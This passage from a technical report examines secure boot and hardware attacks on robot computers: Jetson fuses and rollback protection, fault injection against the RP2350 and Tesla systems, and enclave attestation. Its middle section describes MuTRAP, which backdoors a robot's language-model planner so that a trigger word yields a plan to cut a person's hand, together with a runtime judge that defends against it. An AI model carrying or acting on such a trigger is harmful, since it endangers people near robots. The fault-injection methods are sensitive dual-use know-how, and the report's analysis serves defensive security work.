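NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide to Enable Secure Boot for Jetson Thor* describes a trial mode that lets a maker test the process first by sending the fuse values to the module without burning them. For production, NVIDIA recommends encrypting the file of fuse values. According to NVIDIA's *Factory Secure Key and Expansion Key Provisioning*, the maker encrypts the file on a dedicated security server and the chip holds the key to decrypt it, so a factory worker who copies the file cannot read the secrets in it.

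### Rollback protection

Suppose the fuse counter on an Orin is at 7, meaning the boot software has burned seven of the counter's bits. If an attacker installs version 6, which has a valid signature but a known flaw, the boot software stops because 6 is lower than 7. Version 7 would start normally. Version 8 would also start, but the boot software would burn an eighth bit, after which version 7 could no longer run.

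NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection* explains that an Orin does not have enough fuses to give every component its own counter, so only a configuration table called MB1-BCT has one. The table lists the minimum version of each later component, up to and including UEFI. In NVIDIA's example, if the table requires UEFI version 3 and someone installs version 1, the module stops at the next start.

An attacker might also install an older table that still accepts UEFI version 1. But if that table is version 6 and the fuse counter is at 7, the module rejects the table before reading the list.

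However, the counter does not advance until the maker burns the opt-in fuse. Until then, an attacker can install the old table and the old UEFI together, because both have valid signatures. The maker must also raise the table's own version whenever it raises the minimum for another component. Otherwise the old and new tables have the same version number, and the fuses cannot be used to reject the old one.

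The counter has 128 steps. A maker that raised it every month would use them up in ten years and eight months, although most would probably raise it only after fixing a serious flaw.

Jetson Linux can keep two copies of the start-up software so that a failed update does not leave the robot unable to start. The counter then tracks the older copy's version. This preserves the fallback but leaves a flawed version usable until the maker has updated both copies.

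NVIDIA's list of minimum versions does not include the Linux kernel. The maker can block an old signed kernel by adding its hash to UEFI's database of forbidden software.

### Lost and stolen signing keys

If a maker loses its private key, its robots still start, because the signatures on their existing software remain valid. But the maker can no longer use that key to sign a new bootloader. If the fuses were set for only that key, the maker cannot fix flaws in the bootloader.

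An attacker with a stolen key can sign malicious firmware that every robot using the key will accept. The attacker still has to deliver the firmware, for example through a port or the update system, but the signature check will no longer block it.

Makers can prepare for this by registering several keys. NVIDIA's *PKC Key Revocation* describes three keys for Orin and 16 for Thor. If a maker has registered keys A, B and C on its Orin-based robots and a thief steals A, the maker can send out an update signed with B that permanently disables A. Each robot that installs the update will reject anything signed with A.

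A robot switched off in a warehouse remains vulnerable until it receives the update. A stolen robot also remains vulnerable, since the thief has no reason to install the update. On Thor, the maker may need to update twice, because the chip does not revoke a key that either copy of its start-up software still uses.

Neither chip can revoke its last key, so the maker always has at least one key to sign with. But if someone steals that key, the maker cannot repair the robots already sold. It makes sense to use the other keys for routine updates and keep the last one offline.

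The maker has to decide all this before selling the robot. An Orin needs all three hashes in its fuses from the start. On Thor, the single hash covers the whole list of keys, so the maker cannot add a key later. NVIDIA suggests creating all 16 keys at the start.

A company can also undermine signed boot by leaving a supplier's test key in its products. In July 2024 the security company Binarly published PKfail, a study of personal computers and servers whose makers had done this with the UEFI platform key. The supplier, American Megatrends, had labelled such keys with warnings like "DO NOT TRUST". Binarly found test keys in hundreds of products, with firmware released between 2012 and 2024. Someone had also published one of the private keys on the code-sharing site GitHub, protected only by a four-character password. Anyone with that key could authorise their own signing keys on the affected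 machines and run malicious start-up software with Secure Boot still switched on.

Companies that build robots on Jetson can make a similar mistake by leaving NVIDIA's sample keys in finished products. NVIDIA's software includes sample keys for signing UEFI updates and for signing programs that run in the protected part of the processor. NVIDIA's *Security Keys List* states that makers must change the update keys in finished products and must replace or supersede the key for protected programs. If the maker had burned the fuses, an attacker who used the sample update keys would still need a properly signed bootloader. The sample key for protected programs could be more useful to an attacker who already had root access, since it might let them run their own program next to the robot's secrets.

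### Flaws in the start-up code

In April 2018 the hardware researcher Kate Temkin and the group fail0verflow published attacks on a flaw in the boot ROM of NVIDIA's Tegra X1, the processor in Nintendo's Switch game console and in an early robot module, the Jetson TX1. In USB recovery mode, the boot ROM copied as much data as a connected computer requested, without checking whether it would fit in the space available. The excess overwrote memory that determined what the processor did next, so an attacker could run code before any signature check.

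The attack required physical access, a USB cable and a way to put the device into recovery mode, but no expensive equipment. It gave the attacker control over the whole start-up process. NVIDIA could not correct the boot ROM in chips it had already sold, and Nintendo had sold more than 14 million consoles by then. Later production runs had a corrected chip. Many owners welcomed the flaw because it let them install Linux and their own programs on their consoles.

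NVIDIA has also found flaws in the start-up software of newer Jetsons, but in stages that it can update. Its February 2025 bulletin covers CVE-2024-0148, a flaw in the Orin's UEFI firmware that again involved recovery mode. It let someone with physical access to the module load untrusted code without logging in. An October 2025 bulletin describes another UEFI flaw, CVE-2025-33182, which let a user who already had high privileges corrupt the device tree.

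Software updates fixed both flaws, but an attacker with access to the storage could reinstall an old UEFI version on a robot whose maker never burned the opt-in fuse or raised the minimum versions. The Tegra X1 attack relied on a programming error, but fault injection can also work against a correctly written boot ROM.

### A valid signature on a dangerous model

UEFI does not check AI models. A model is normally stored on the main file system, which the standard Jetson start-up process does not verify. Someone with root access could replace the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and the signature checks would still pass at the next start. Disk encryption does not prevent this, because the running system encrypts whatever a root user writes.

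A robot maker can extend the checks to the model by keeping it on a read-only disk protected by dm-verity, a Linux feature that verifies each block when the system reads it. NVIDIA lists a broader check in DriveOS 7.0, its software for cars, which covers the version of the file system as well as its integrity.

*How Robot AI Model Poisoning Turns Firmware Supply Chain Attacks Into Physical Safety Risks*, by the security company VicOne, recommends comparing model weights with known hashes before installing an update. It cites Unitree's update flaw as evidence that attackers can compromise the signing system, but Unitree had encrypted those updates without signing them, so the example is a poor one. Checking hashes is still useful against a model altered after its release, but it does not help if the approved version is already malicious.

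Researchers at Binghamton University built such a model and presented it at IROS, a major robotics conference, in 2026. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) attack robots that use a large language model to turn a request such as "Make coffee" into a list of actions. The language model runs on a central server. Each robot has a soft prompt, which it sends with each request. This small set of learned numbers adapts the general model to a setting such as a kitchen.

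The attacker in this scenario cannot access the robot's hardware or change the central model. They supply the training data for the soft prompt, or have access to the system that trains it. They add examples in which a trigger word appears in the request and the correct answer is a harmful plan. Training then minimises the sum of two errors:

**total error = error on normal requests + error on requests with a trigger**

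The first term keeps the robot useful, so its owner has little reason to suspect anything, while the second trains it in the harmful behaviour. The researchers also developed an automatic way to choose effective trigger words, and tested attacks with up to 20. Many existing defences look for a single word with an unusually strong effect, so spreading the attack over several words makes it harder to detect.

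In a simulated household, the compromised planner still performed well on ordinary requests. The attack that used the nonsense word "herical" to make it plan to cut a person's hand succeeded 100% of the time. The researchers also tested the attack on a real robot with an arm. DeGeurin (2026), in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*, describes a robot meant to slice fruit cutting a model of a human hand instead. *Demo Videos of MuTRAP* shows only one harmful plan and one harmless plan on the real robot, which establishes that the attack can work but not how often.

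Secure boot would not have prevented this attack, which changed neither the robot's firmware nor the central language model. If the maker had signed the soft prompt, it would have signed the poisoned version. The attacker needs someone to include the trigger in a request, but that is fairly easy when the robot takes instructions from anyone nearby.

The same research group proposes checking the robot's plans as they run. In *PROTEA* (2026), a language model judges whether the robot should continue. The researchers compare three versions. The first judges the whole plan using a full description of the surroundings, and the second does the same with irrelevant objects left out. The third, PROTEA itself, judges each action separately and records how the surroundings have changed. This can help when individual actions look harmless but the sequence is dangerous, such as picking up a knife and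 then moving towards a hand.

The judge may stop a harmless task or miss a harmful one, and its answers can vary with the model and prompt. It also needs protection against tampering, so secure boot is still useful for the computer that runs it.

### Keys that must outlast the robot

A robot sold in 2026 may still be working in 2041, with the same key hash in its fuses. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who can find those primes can work out the private key. The public key comes with the firmware, so an attacker can copy it and spend years trying to find the primes. If they succeeded, they could sign firmware for every robot that uses that key.

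The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number was 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026. It then rose to 862 bits and, 16 days later, to 896 bits, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026). Both times, AI agents adapted existing software to run on graphics processors. Stephen Weis of Anthropic, who set the second record, said many organisations with large numbers of these processors could now break 1024-bit keys.

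Jetson's keys are much longer. Orin and Thor require at least 3072 bits for RSA keys in the fuses. By the usual estimate for the best known factoring method, a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work to factor as an 896-bit number, and a 2048-bit number takes tens of billions of times as much as an 896-bit number. A 3072-bit number takes several million times as much work as a 2048-bit number. The records do not threaten these keys directly, though they show that estimates of what is practical can change within weeks.

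A large quantum computer would be a more serious threat, because it could break RSA keys of any practical length. It could also break ECDSA, the elliptic-curve signature method that is the other common choice for Jetson. A draft plan NIST published in November 2024 would disallow both methods after 2035, well within the life of some robots.

Jetson already accepts one alternative, XMSS, a hash-based signature scheme that should withstand attacks by quantum computers. NVIDIA's list of security keys mentions XMSS only for Orin, but its fuse instructions and Thor guide include it for Thor as well.

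XMSS keys are awkward to manage because each can produce only a limited number of signatures, and the maker must track which parts of the key it has used. Reusing a part could let an attacker forge a signature. Restoring an old backup of the signing computer can cause this reuse, so precautions against losing a key need extra care.

A maker using Thor can postpone the change. The Thor guide shows a list of 16 keys, with four RSA keys first, then eight ECDSA and four XMSS. The maker could sign with RSA now and later revoke the first 12 keys, leaving only XMSS. Until then, the robot accepts a signature from any key on the list, so its protection is only as strong as the weakest key.

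Orin does not offer this option, because its three keys must all have the same type and strength. A maker that burns RSA keys into an Orin in 2026 cannot switch the boot ROM check to XMSS later without replacing the module.

The UEFI stage currently uses RSA signatures on both families, so even a robot with XMSS keys in its fuses relies on RSA to check its kernel. NVIDIA's sample commands create 2048-bit RSA keys. This is easier to correct because UEFI's keys are not in the fuses and UEFI can be replaced. NVIDIA could add a newer signature method, and the robot maker could install it with an update signed by the key in the fuses.

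## Raspberry Pi's RP2350 and Tesla's computers: breaking secure boot with physical faults

Someone with physical access to a processor can make it malfunction while it checks a signature, a technique called fault injection. Between 2021 and 2026, researchers used it to bypass secure boot on the RP2350, a microcontroller that costs about a dollar, and on several computers used in Tesla cars, without breaking any cryptography. All the attacks needed physical access to the chip, so the threat comes more from thieves, owners and repairers than from remote attackers. None of the targets was a robot, but robots contain the same kinds of chip.

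### How a fault gets past a sound check

Checking a signature involves a long calculation that ends with the processor comparing two numbers. If they match, the processor continues starting up, and if they don't, it stops. Nobody knows a practical way to forge the signature, but a brief drop in voltage may be enough to disturb the comparison.

A processor works in steps set by a clock. During each step, signals pass through a series of transistors, and at the end the processor stores whatever has arrived. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, so if the supply dips at the wrong moment, some signals arrive late and the processor stores an old or incorrect value. It may then skip an instruction or treat a false condition as true. When the voltage recovers, the chip continues running normally from the wrong point in the program.

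Engineers call such a disturbance a glitch. Raspberry Pi's *Understanding RP2350's security features* (2025) lists voltage changes, false clock signals, electromagnetic pulses, laser light and extreme temperatures as ways to cause one. Voltage equipment is the cheapest but tends to disturb a large part of the chip at once. A laser can change a single bit, but the attacker has to expose the silicon first.

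Most attempts fail because a typical fault either has no effect or crashes the chip, as Werling, Kühnapfel and colleagues (2023) explain in *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023*. The attacker therefore automates the process with a small controller that starts the chip, disturbs it, checks for a sign of success and restarts it.

Suppose that one attempt in 10,000 succeeds and that each attempt takes half a second. The attacker needs 10,000 attempts on average, which take 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes. Now suppose the chip counts the attempts it detects and erases its key after the tenth. The attacker has only ten attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

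**1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰ ≈ 0.001**

or about 0.1 per cent. This assumes that the chip detects every attempt, which the contest described below puts in doubt. If the attacker finds a kind of fault that the detectors never register, the counter stays at zero and the average time is 83 minutes again.

The code under attack is often in the boot ROM, which no update can change because it is permanently wired into the chip. Later firmware can't make up for the weakness either, because it runs only after the boot ROM has chosen what to start, and by then the attacker's code may be running instead. The maker has to design a new chip with boot code that still behaves safely when an instruction is skipped.

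In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) used voltage faults to re-enable a disabled bootloader on NVIDIA's Tegra X2 and run their own code with the highest privileges. They could then extract the bootloader's firmware and the keys that decrypt later start-up stages. Tesla had used the chip in an earlier Autopilot computer, and NVIDIA also sold it to robot makers in the Jetson TX2 module.

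### The RP2350 contest

The RP2350 is a microcontroller from Raspberry Pi, a British company known for small, cheap computers. Robot makers use microcontrollers like it to drive motors, though Raspberry Pi says its products are not intended for safety-critical applications. The chip has secure boot and one-time fuses for keys and settings. To defend against faults, it has four glitch detectors and a redundancy coprocessor, a circuit that double-checks important steps in the boot ROM. Chaos Computer Club's *Of Boot Vectors and Double Glitches* describes it as one of the first generally available microcontrollers with active defences against faults.

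Raspberry Pi launched the RP2350 in August 2024 and invited the public to break its security. According to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 hacking challenge* (2024), contestants had to extract a secret 128-bit number from the fuses. Secure boot was on, and the chip's firmware blocked access to the secret at every start. The prize was $10,000 for the first success within a month. Nobody succeeded, so on 5 September the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to 31 December.

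By then it had four valid entries. Raspberry Pi paid the full $20,000 for each, according to *Security through transparency*, its January 2025 announcement of the results. A fifth attack came from Hextree, a security training company that had helped set up the contest and that Raspberry Pi had hired to evaluate the chip's defences.

**Aedan Cullen** attacked the chip while it was reading its settings from the fuses. The chip also reads a fixed test pattern at about the same time to detect a power failure. Cullen found that if the fuses lost power just after the chip had read the pattern, they kept returning the pattern, and the chip accepted it as its settings. Those settings happened to open the debug port and start a second pair of processor cores that secure boot does not cover, which made the secret easy to read.

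Marius Muench, of the University of Birmingham, attacked the reboot function. One type of reboot makes the chip run code already in its working memory without checking a signature, and only signed firmware is supposed to be able to request it. Muench loaded unsigned code, sent an ordinary reboot command and used a voltage fault to make the chip skip one instruction, which turned the command into a request for the unchecked reboot. Raspberry Pi had hardened the code that received the command against faults, but not the code that carried it out. Muench spent several months on the attack.

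Kévin Courdesses ground away part of the RP2350's package and fired a laser at the back of the silicon. The laser caused a fault after the chip had loaded his unsigned firmware but before it calculated the hash. The fault made the chip hash a different, validly signed file, so the signature check passed and the chip ran the unsigned firmware.

Hextree used electromagnetic pulses to disturb two instructions that should have locked part of the fuses. Disturbing both left the secret readable over USB.

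**IOActive**, a security company, opened the chip and photographed the fuses that hold the secret instead of using faults. Its team took the pictures with a focused ion beam, an instrument that chip makers use to analyse failures. The pictures showed whether at least one fuse in each neighbouring pair was set, but not which one. Raspberry Pi accepted this as a winning entry although it recovered only part of the information.

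Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives costs for three of the attacks. Keysight sells test equipment for this kind of work, so it has some interest in presenting the threat as serious, but the contestants' own descriptions also show that two of them used modest resources.

| Attack | Equipment | Result | Chip revision of July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cullen | Voltage equipment, well under $1,000 | Debug port open | Fixed |
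| Muench | Voltage equipment, relatively cheap | Unsigned code runs | Fixed |
| Courdesses | Home-built laser, under €1,000 | Unsigned firmware passes the check | Fixed |
| Hextree | Electromagnetic pulse equipment | Locked fuses readable | Fixed |
| IOActive | Ion beam at $400–600 an hour, for several days | Partial image of the fuses | Not fixed |

At those rates, three eight-hour days with the ion beam would cost between $9,600 and $14,400. That is too much for someone who wants to unlock one cheap device, but affordable for a company that wants a competitor's firmware key. The voltage attacks are also suited to modchips, small add-on circuits that repeat an attack automatically. Keysight notes that these usually cost less than $100. Their buyers would not need the skill that Muench took several months to apply. Bits and Bytes Security's *Reproducing the RP2350 OTP Power Glitch Attack*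 (2026) describes an independent researcher working through Cullen's attack and its pitfalls.

### Why the detectors missed the faults

Each glitch detector contains two small memory cells that should always match. If a disturbance flips only one, the mismatch resets the chip. A delay in one of the cells is meant to catch faults that flip both.

The detectors sense only what happens in their own part of the circuit. IOActive's *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI countermeasures* (2025) notes that they do not monitor the separate power supply that Cullen interrupted. They also sit at four fixed locations. Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Security through Transparency* that an electromagnetic pulse can disturb a small area between them, and a laser affects an even smaller area.

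Muench's attack disturbed the main supply, which the detectors cover, but they were calibrated for a 150 MHz clock and the USB bootloader runs on a slower one. Raspberry Pi now warns that the detectors work less well at low clock speeds and that attacks are more likely to succeed during the boot ROM stage, which is when secure boot depends on the detectors.

IOActive also measured how well the detectors catch ordinary voltage faults. Its engineers ran a simple counting program and recorded how often a fault changed the count without triggering a detector. With the detectors at the lowest of their four sensitivity settings, almost 14% of attempts succeeded in the most successful test. The second setting was no better. At the third, nearly 7% succeeded.

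At the highest setting, the success rate fell to about one in 625,000. IOActive considers this protection highly effective, but its equipment could make around 30 attempts a second, so a success took a little under six hours on average. A real attack would probably take much longer, because IOActive's test program repeated the vulnerable instruction constantly and signalled exactly when to act, whereas real firmware may perform a sensitive step only once each time it starts. With further checks in the software, IOActive thinks the attack could take several months.

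These measurements suggest that the maker's settings matter as much as the circuit. The detectors are off by default, and a maker who turns them on must also choose their sensitivity. Raspberry Pi recommends enabling them through the fuses, because if firmware enables them at start-up, the chip is unprotected until that firmware runs.

When a detector triggers, it only resets the chip, and the attacker can try again immediately. An attacker can keep trying for six hours only because the RP2350 does not limit the number of attempts. The chip in the earlier calculation, which erases its key after ten detections, would stop an attacker who relied on the main power supply and the highest setting, but not Cullen, whose attack did not trigger the detectors.

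### The revised chip and the attacks that followed

In July 2025 Raspberry Pi released a revised RP2350, called A4, that fixed the flaws behind all four fault attacks. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* explains that its engineers changed the chip's wiring layers to install a new boot ROM and to protect the fuses when their power fails. Raspberry Pi stopped making the old version, withdrew its remaining stock from sale, and set the price of a single chip at $1.10.

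By then the company had sold more than half a million boards with the RP2350, and their boot ROMs will stay as they are. Makers of existing products with the old chip can block Muench's attack by setting a fuse that disables the dangerous type of reboot. They can block Hextree's by disabling the USB bootloader, but can then no longer update the device over USB. Raspberry Pi had no such remedy for the attacks by Cullen and Courdesses.

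The ion-beam attack still works on the revised chip, but Raspberry Pi recommends a way of storing secrets that makes the attack's pictures less useful. If a key bit is next to an empty fuse, the picture shows the bit directly. A device maker can instead store each bit next to its opposite, so that a 1 becomes the pair 1,0 and a 0 becomes 0,1. Every pair then has exactly one fuse set, so all pairs look the same in the picture. This halves the space available for secrets, and it fails if someone develops a way to tell the two fuses apart.

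In November 2026, Plin (2026) reported a new attack in *Shoot on (Core)Sight* that works on the A4 with its detectors at maximum sensitivity. Plin carried it out as an intern at Ledger, a French maker of devices for storing cryptocurrency keys.

The chip stores the instruction to disable its debug port in eight copies. Three are enough to keep the port closed, so a fault in one or two copies doesn't open it. However, firmware can override the instruction at any time through a single register, a small piece of working memory without this redundancy. Plin used a laser to set the bits in this register that re-enable the port.

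Finding the two sensitive spots took most of the effort. While a test program repeatedly changed the register, Plin photographed the faint infrared light that transistors give off when they switch. Comparing many long exposures showed which areas to search. The scan that found the spots covered about 0.006% of the chip's logic area.

The firmware had already locked the secret, so opening the debug port was not enough to read it. Plin therefore used a rescue function that resets the chip and stops it before the firmware runs. With the lock no longer in place, Plin could reopen the port and read the secret. Once calibrated, the laser could restore debug access in as little as five seconds.

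Plin tested only one chip, and preparing it required destructive work on the package. The equipment cost about $250,000, compared with under $1,000 for Cullen's attack on the original version. By that measure the revision succeeded, since it made the known attacks far more expensive. Firmware cannot fully prevent the new attack, because the rescue function stops the firmware from running. Plin informed Raspberry Pi in July 2026 and proposes protecting the register with the same redundancy as the fuses.

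The price of a laser attack may also fall. *Fraktal Unveils a Low-Cost Open Source Raspberry Pi Pico-Powered Laser Fault Injection* reports that Fraktal, a security company, has published a design for a laser rig that anyone can build for less than €500. Fraktal's Janne Taponen compares this with laboratory equipment worth hundreds of thousands of euros. The rig may not be precise enough for Plin's attack, since the two spots are less than two thousandths of a millimetre apart.

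Raspberry Pi's second contest, which began in July 2025, offers $20,000 to anyone who can work out the firmware encryption key by measuring the chip's power use. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026) reports that nobody had won after almost six months. The company then removed one of the defences to make the task easier and extended the deadline to 31 October 2026. The unclaimed prize is only modest evidence of security, since the first contest also had no winner in its first month.

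### Tesla's infotainment computer

Werling and colleagues, most of them at the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin), presented their attack on Tesla's infotainment computer at the Black Hat security conference in August 2023. This computer runs the car's central screen. They assumed the attacker was the car's owner, who might want to activate features without paying or avoid repair restrictions.

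The researchers call Tesla's secure boot design a good example. In 2014 Tesla's software had fixed passwords and no signatures, but by 2023 it had a complete chain of trust from the processor to the file system. That chain includes the dm-verity check, which robot makers can use on a Jetson.

The boot chain begins in a small security processor inside the computer's AMD chip. As on a Jetson, the boot ROM checks the firmware's public key against a stored hash. The researchers replaced the key with their own and used a voltage fault to get past this check. The boot ROM then verified the altered firmware with their key and accepted it. They had also altered each later stage to accept the next, so the rest of the chain loaded their version of Linux.

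With full control of the infotainment computer, the researchers turned on the rear seat heaters, which Tesla sold as a paid extra on some cars. The setting is stored in a separate controller called the gateway, and it remained after a restart. This worked only with older gateway firmware. Tesla told the researchers that since release 2022.44 the gateway has required a valid signature to change that setting, as it already did for others. An attacker who controls the infotainment computer would now also need a flaw in the gateway to change these settings. A robot's joint controller could likewise require a signature before it accepts a higher speed limit from the main computer.

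The researchers also extracted secrets from the AMD chip's built-in TPM. One was the key that identifies the car to Tesla's servers. Others unlocked the encrypted storage, which can hold the owner's contacts, call logs, places visited and Wi-Fi passwords. A thief could use these secrets, but so could an independent repairer who needs to move a car's identity to a replacement computer.

The attack required access to the circuit board but little money. TechRadar's *Some of the top AMD chips are suffering a serious security flaw* puts the equipment for the group's related attack on AMD's TPM at about $200 and the time at several hours. The attacker also has to repeat the fault each time the computer starts. Tesla was "relieved" about this, according to the researchers, and did not comment on the stolen car key. The need to repeat the fault offers less protection than it appears to, because the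 computer seldom restarts and a modchip could repeat the fault automatically.

AMD had known about the weakness since 2021. It confirmed in its August 2023 bulletin, *fTPM Voltage Fault Injection*, that three generations of processors were vulnerable, but stated that physical attacks were outside its threat model, the set of attacks a product is supposed to resist. AMD did not offer a firmware fix, but suggested that computer makers investigate whether a separate security controller could help.

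Two years later, researchers reported a similar attack on a fourth generation, in a Ryzen 8600G. AMD's notice, reproduced in Vulners' *Physical Attacks Leading to Bypass of ASP Boot ROM Secure Boot* (2025), again put the attack outside the company's threat model. AMD has been more flexible with server chips. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists December 2025 updates against another physical attack that the company also considered out of scope.

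AMD's position is reasonable for a desktop computer in a locked office, but harder to accept for a processor in a car or a delivery robot, which is often within reach of strangers. A robot maker who buys such a chip needs to read its threat model as well as its list of security features.

### Tesla's Autopilot computer

In December 2023, members of the same group showed at the Chaos Communication Congress that they had also broken into Autopilot, the computer that handles driver assistance. This computer is more like a robot's main computer, since it takes in camera images, runs AI models and controls movement.

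Autopilot uses a Tesla-designed chip whose security system checks signatures at start-up. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2024) describes how the researchers used a voltage fault during this check to load a recovery version of Linux that let them log in. The security system had its own power supply line, so they could disturb it more easily without crashing the rest of the chip, but they still needed several months to get the fault right.

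Secure-IC's *How researchers attacked and broke TESLA Autopilot using Voltage glitch* puts the equipment cost at £520. Keysight calls the method basic, expects any professional laboratory could repeat it, and is surprised that the chip had no protection against faults. Both companies sell products or services in this field.

The researchers gained root access. According to the summary of their talk, Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), they could extract program code, user data and a unique key that identifies the computer to Tesla's servers. They recovered video of earlier drives but could not access some other data because it was encrypted. They also found code for "Elon Mode", a hidden setting that lets the car drive without requiring the driver's hands on the wheel.

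The researchers did not show that they could make a car drive dangerously, but root access to a computer that steers the car would be a starting point for doing so. A similar attack on a robot could let its owner replace the AI model or remove a limit on the robot's behaviour.

They gave crash investigation as one reason for the work, because the protection that keeps competitors away from Tesla's code also keeps outsiders away from camera recordings. Access to crash data mattered in a later court case. According to FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in 243m ruling* (2025), which quotes the Washington Post, Tesla said it could not find data about a crash. The plaintiffs' lawyers then hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who found the data within minutes in a copy of the Autopilot unit's memory, without using fault injection. Investigators may one day need similar evidence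 from a robot that has injured someone, and strong encryption could leave the maker as the only party able to provide it.

### Countermeasures and their price

**Repeated checks** force the attacker to cause several faults in one attempt. If one fault succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, two independent faults succeed together once in 100 million. At half a second per attempt, the average time rises from 83 minutes to about 19 months. But the two faults may not be independent, because an attacker who has learned to cause the first can often cause the second in the same way. Hextree's double fault worked fairly reliably, and Raspberry Pi has since lowered its estimate of how difficult it is to cause multiple faults.

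Extra checks add little to the price of a chip, but programmers have to put them in the right places. The RP2350's boot ROM uses the redundancy coprocessor extensively, but a manufacturer's own firmware benefits only if its programmers add the instructions by hand. Muench's attack succeeded in the gap between a hardened function and an unhardened one. When the coprocessor finds an error, it halts every core. That is sensible during start-up, but if it happened while a robot was moving, another controller would have to bring the motors safely to a stop.

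**Random delays** are meant to make the fault harder to time, but Raspberry Pi now advises makers not to use them because they can make an attack easier. The RP2350's coprocessor can wait between 0 and 127 clock cycles before an instruction. Each delay takes less than a microsecond at full speed, so the delays barely slow the chip. If an attacker had to guess among 128 equally likely delays, a success rate of one in 10,000 would fall to one in 1.28 million, and the average time to succeed would rise to about a week. However, Hextree found that an attacker can measure the delays from outside the chip.

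Sensors can detect disturbances that software cannot, but each kind covers only certain faults. *Black-box Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Memory* (Hériveaux, 2020) describes an attack on a dedicated security chip with voltage sensors and a metal shield over the circuit. Hériveaux used a laser because the chip had no defence against one.

More sensitive detectors can also raise more false alarms. A robot's motors draw large currents when they start or change direction, which can disturb the power supply to nearby electronics. A false alarm would only restart a desktop device, but restarting a chip in the knee of a walking humanoid could make the robot fall. Makers would have to test the highest setting under realistic loads, and might reasonably choose a lower one while the robot is moving. The RP2350 measurements show how much protection they could lose that way. A chip that erased its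 keys after ten detections would be even riskier, because ten false alarms over several years could disable a working robot unless the counter reset itself after a while.

**Separate keys for each device** limit what an attacker gains from a fault attack, though they do not prevent one. Raspberry Pi recommends them for this reason. The key that the TU Berlin group took from a Tesla identified only that car, whereas the outer encryption key in one Unitree G1 worked on every G1. With separate keys, an attacker has to open each robot individually, and the maker can block a stolen identity on its servers. However, the maker needs a more complicated factory process and has to record which key belongs to which robot.

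Robots of the same model run the same firmware even if each has its own keys. An attacker who decrypts one robot's firmware can search it for programming errors, and an error in the wireless update program may let the attacker target every robot of that model without opening them.

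## The 2025 memory-bus attacks: how far secure enclaves can be trusted

A key unique to one robot helps only while it stays secret, and the main purpose of a secure enclave is to protect it. In 2025 two groups of researchers used cheap circuit boards to get keys and protected data out of the enclaves in Intel and AMD server processors. Robots seldom contain those processors. They are more likely to use Arm TrustZone, a TPM or a separate secure element, and researchers have extracted keys from all of these by other methods.

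### What an enclave would do in a robot

An enclave could hold the private key that identifies the robot to its operator, so that an intruder in the Linux system could not impersonate the robot from another computer.

An enclave could also check the commands sent to the motors. *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted* (Hasan and Mohan, 2023) presents such a check, called SCATE, and tests it on a ground rover, a flight controller, a robotic arm and a syringe pump. When the control program issues a command, the processor switches to a protected mode, where a separate program compares the command with fixed rules, such as a permitted range of speeds.

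The rover's control program runs every 200 milliseconds and issues four commands. Because of this switching, checking all four made each run take 261 milliseconds, so the program missed its deadline. SCATE instead checks only two, chosen at random so that an attacker cannot predict which commands will go unchecked.

If SCATE picked every command equally often, it would catch a given false command half the time. An attacker who repeated the command for one second (five runs) would have a (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, chance of escaping detection. But on average, one false command would reach the motor before SCATE caught one. A walking humanoid's faster control loops would leave much less time for checking.

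Both SCATE and the earlier robotic-vehicle check in *Protecting Actuators in Safety-Critical IoT Systems from Control Spoofing Attacks* (2019) are research prototypes. Hasan and Mohan also exclude attackers with physical access, who could connect their own controller to the motor.

A fleet operator could also use an enclave's attestation to check which firmware the robot is running. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) collects proposals for doing this with drones.

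### One attestation exchange

Suppose a warehouse operator wants to check a robot's firmware before letting it join the network.

1. While the robot starts, each stage hashes the next and adds the hash to a register in the enclave. Software cannot set this register to a value of its choice. It can only combine the existing value with a new hash.
2. The operator's server sends the robot a new random number as a challenge.
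3. The enclave signs the register value together with the random number, using a private key that never leaves the enclave.
4. The server checks that the signature belongs to a genuine chip, that the random number is the one it just sent, and that the register value is on its list of approved firmware.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) sets out these same checks for servers. The random number stops a robot from replaying an answer it recorded before someone altered its firmware.

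The earlier toy hash, which multiplies each number by its position and keeps the last two digits of the sum, shows how the register works. The register starts at 0. If the bootloader's hash is 36, the register becomes 0 × 1 + 36 × 2 = 72. If the motion software's hash is 20, the next sum is 72 × 1 + 20 × 2 = 112, so the register ends at 12, the value on the approved list. An altered bootloader with a hash of 16 would change the register to 32 and then 72, so the server would refuse the robot. With a real hash function, nobody knows a practical way to add another entry that returns the register to the approved value.

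The operator can leave the comparison to another party. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) describes an Internet Engineering Task Force model in which one party compares the measurements and another decides what to do about the result. For instance, an independent laboratory could compare a robot's measurements, and a hospital could then decide whether to admit the robot.

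A valid attestation may still come from the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which tested seven ways of tying attestation to a network connection. None stopped an attacker from passing off a compromised server as a genuine one by relaying the genuine server's answers. An altered robot might likewise forward the operator's challenge to an unaltered robot and return its answer. The operator could detect this by recording which key belongs to which robot, provided nobody can copy the keys.

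Researchers have now copied the signing key on servers, which lets an attacker sign any register value. They have also changed the stored register value, which makes the enclave itself sign a false report.

### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

Companies that rent cloud servers often don't want the server's owner to read their data. Intel's SGX protects individual programs from the owner, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one server. In all three, the processor encrypts protected data before writing it to memory.

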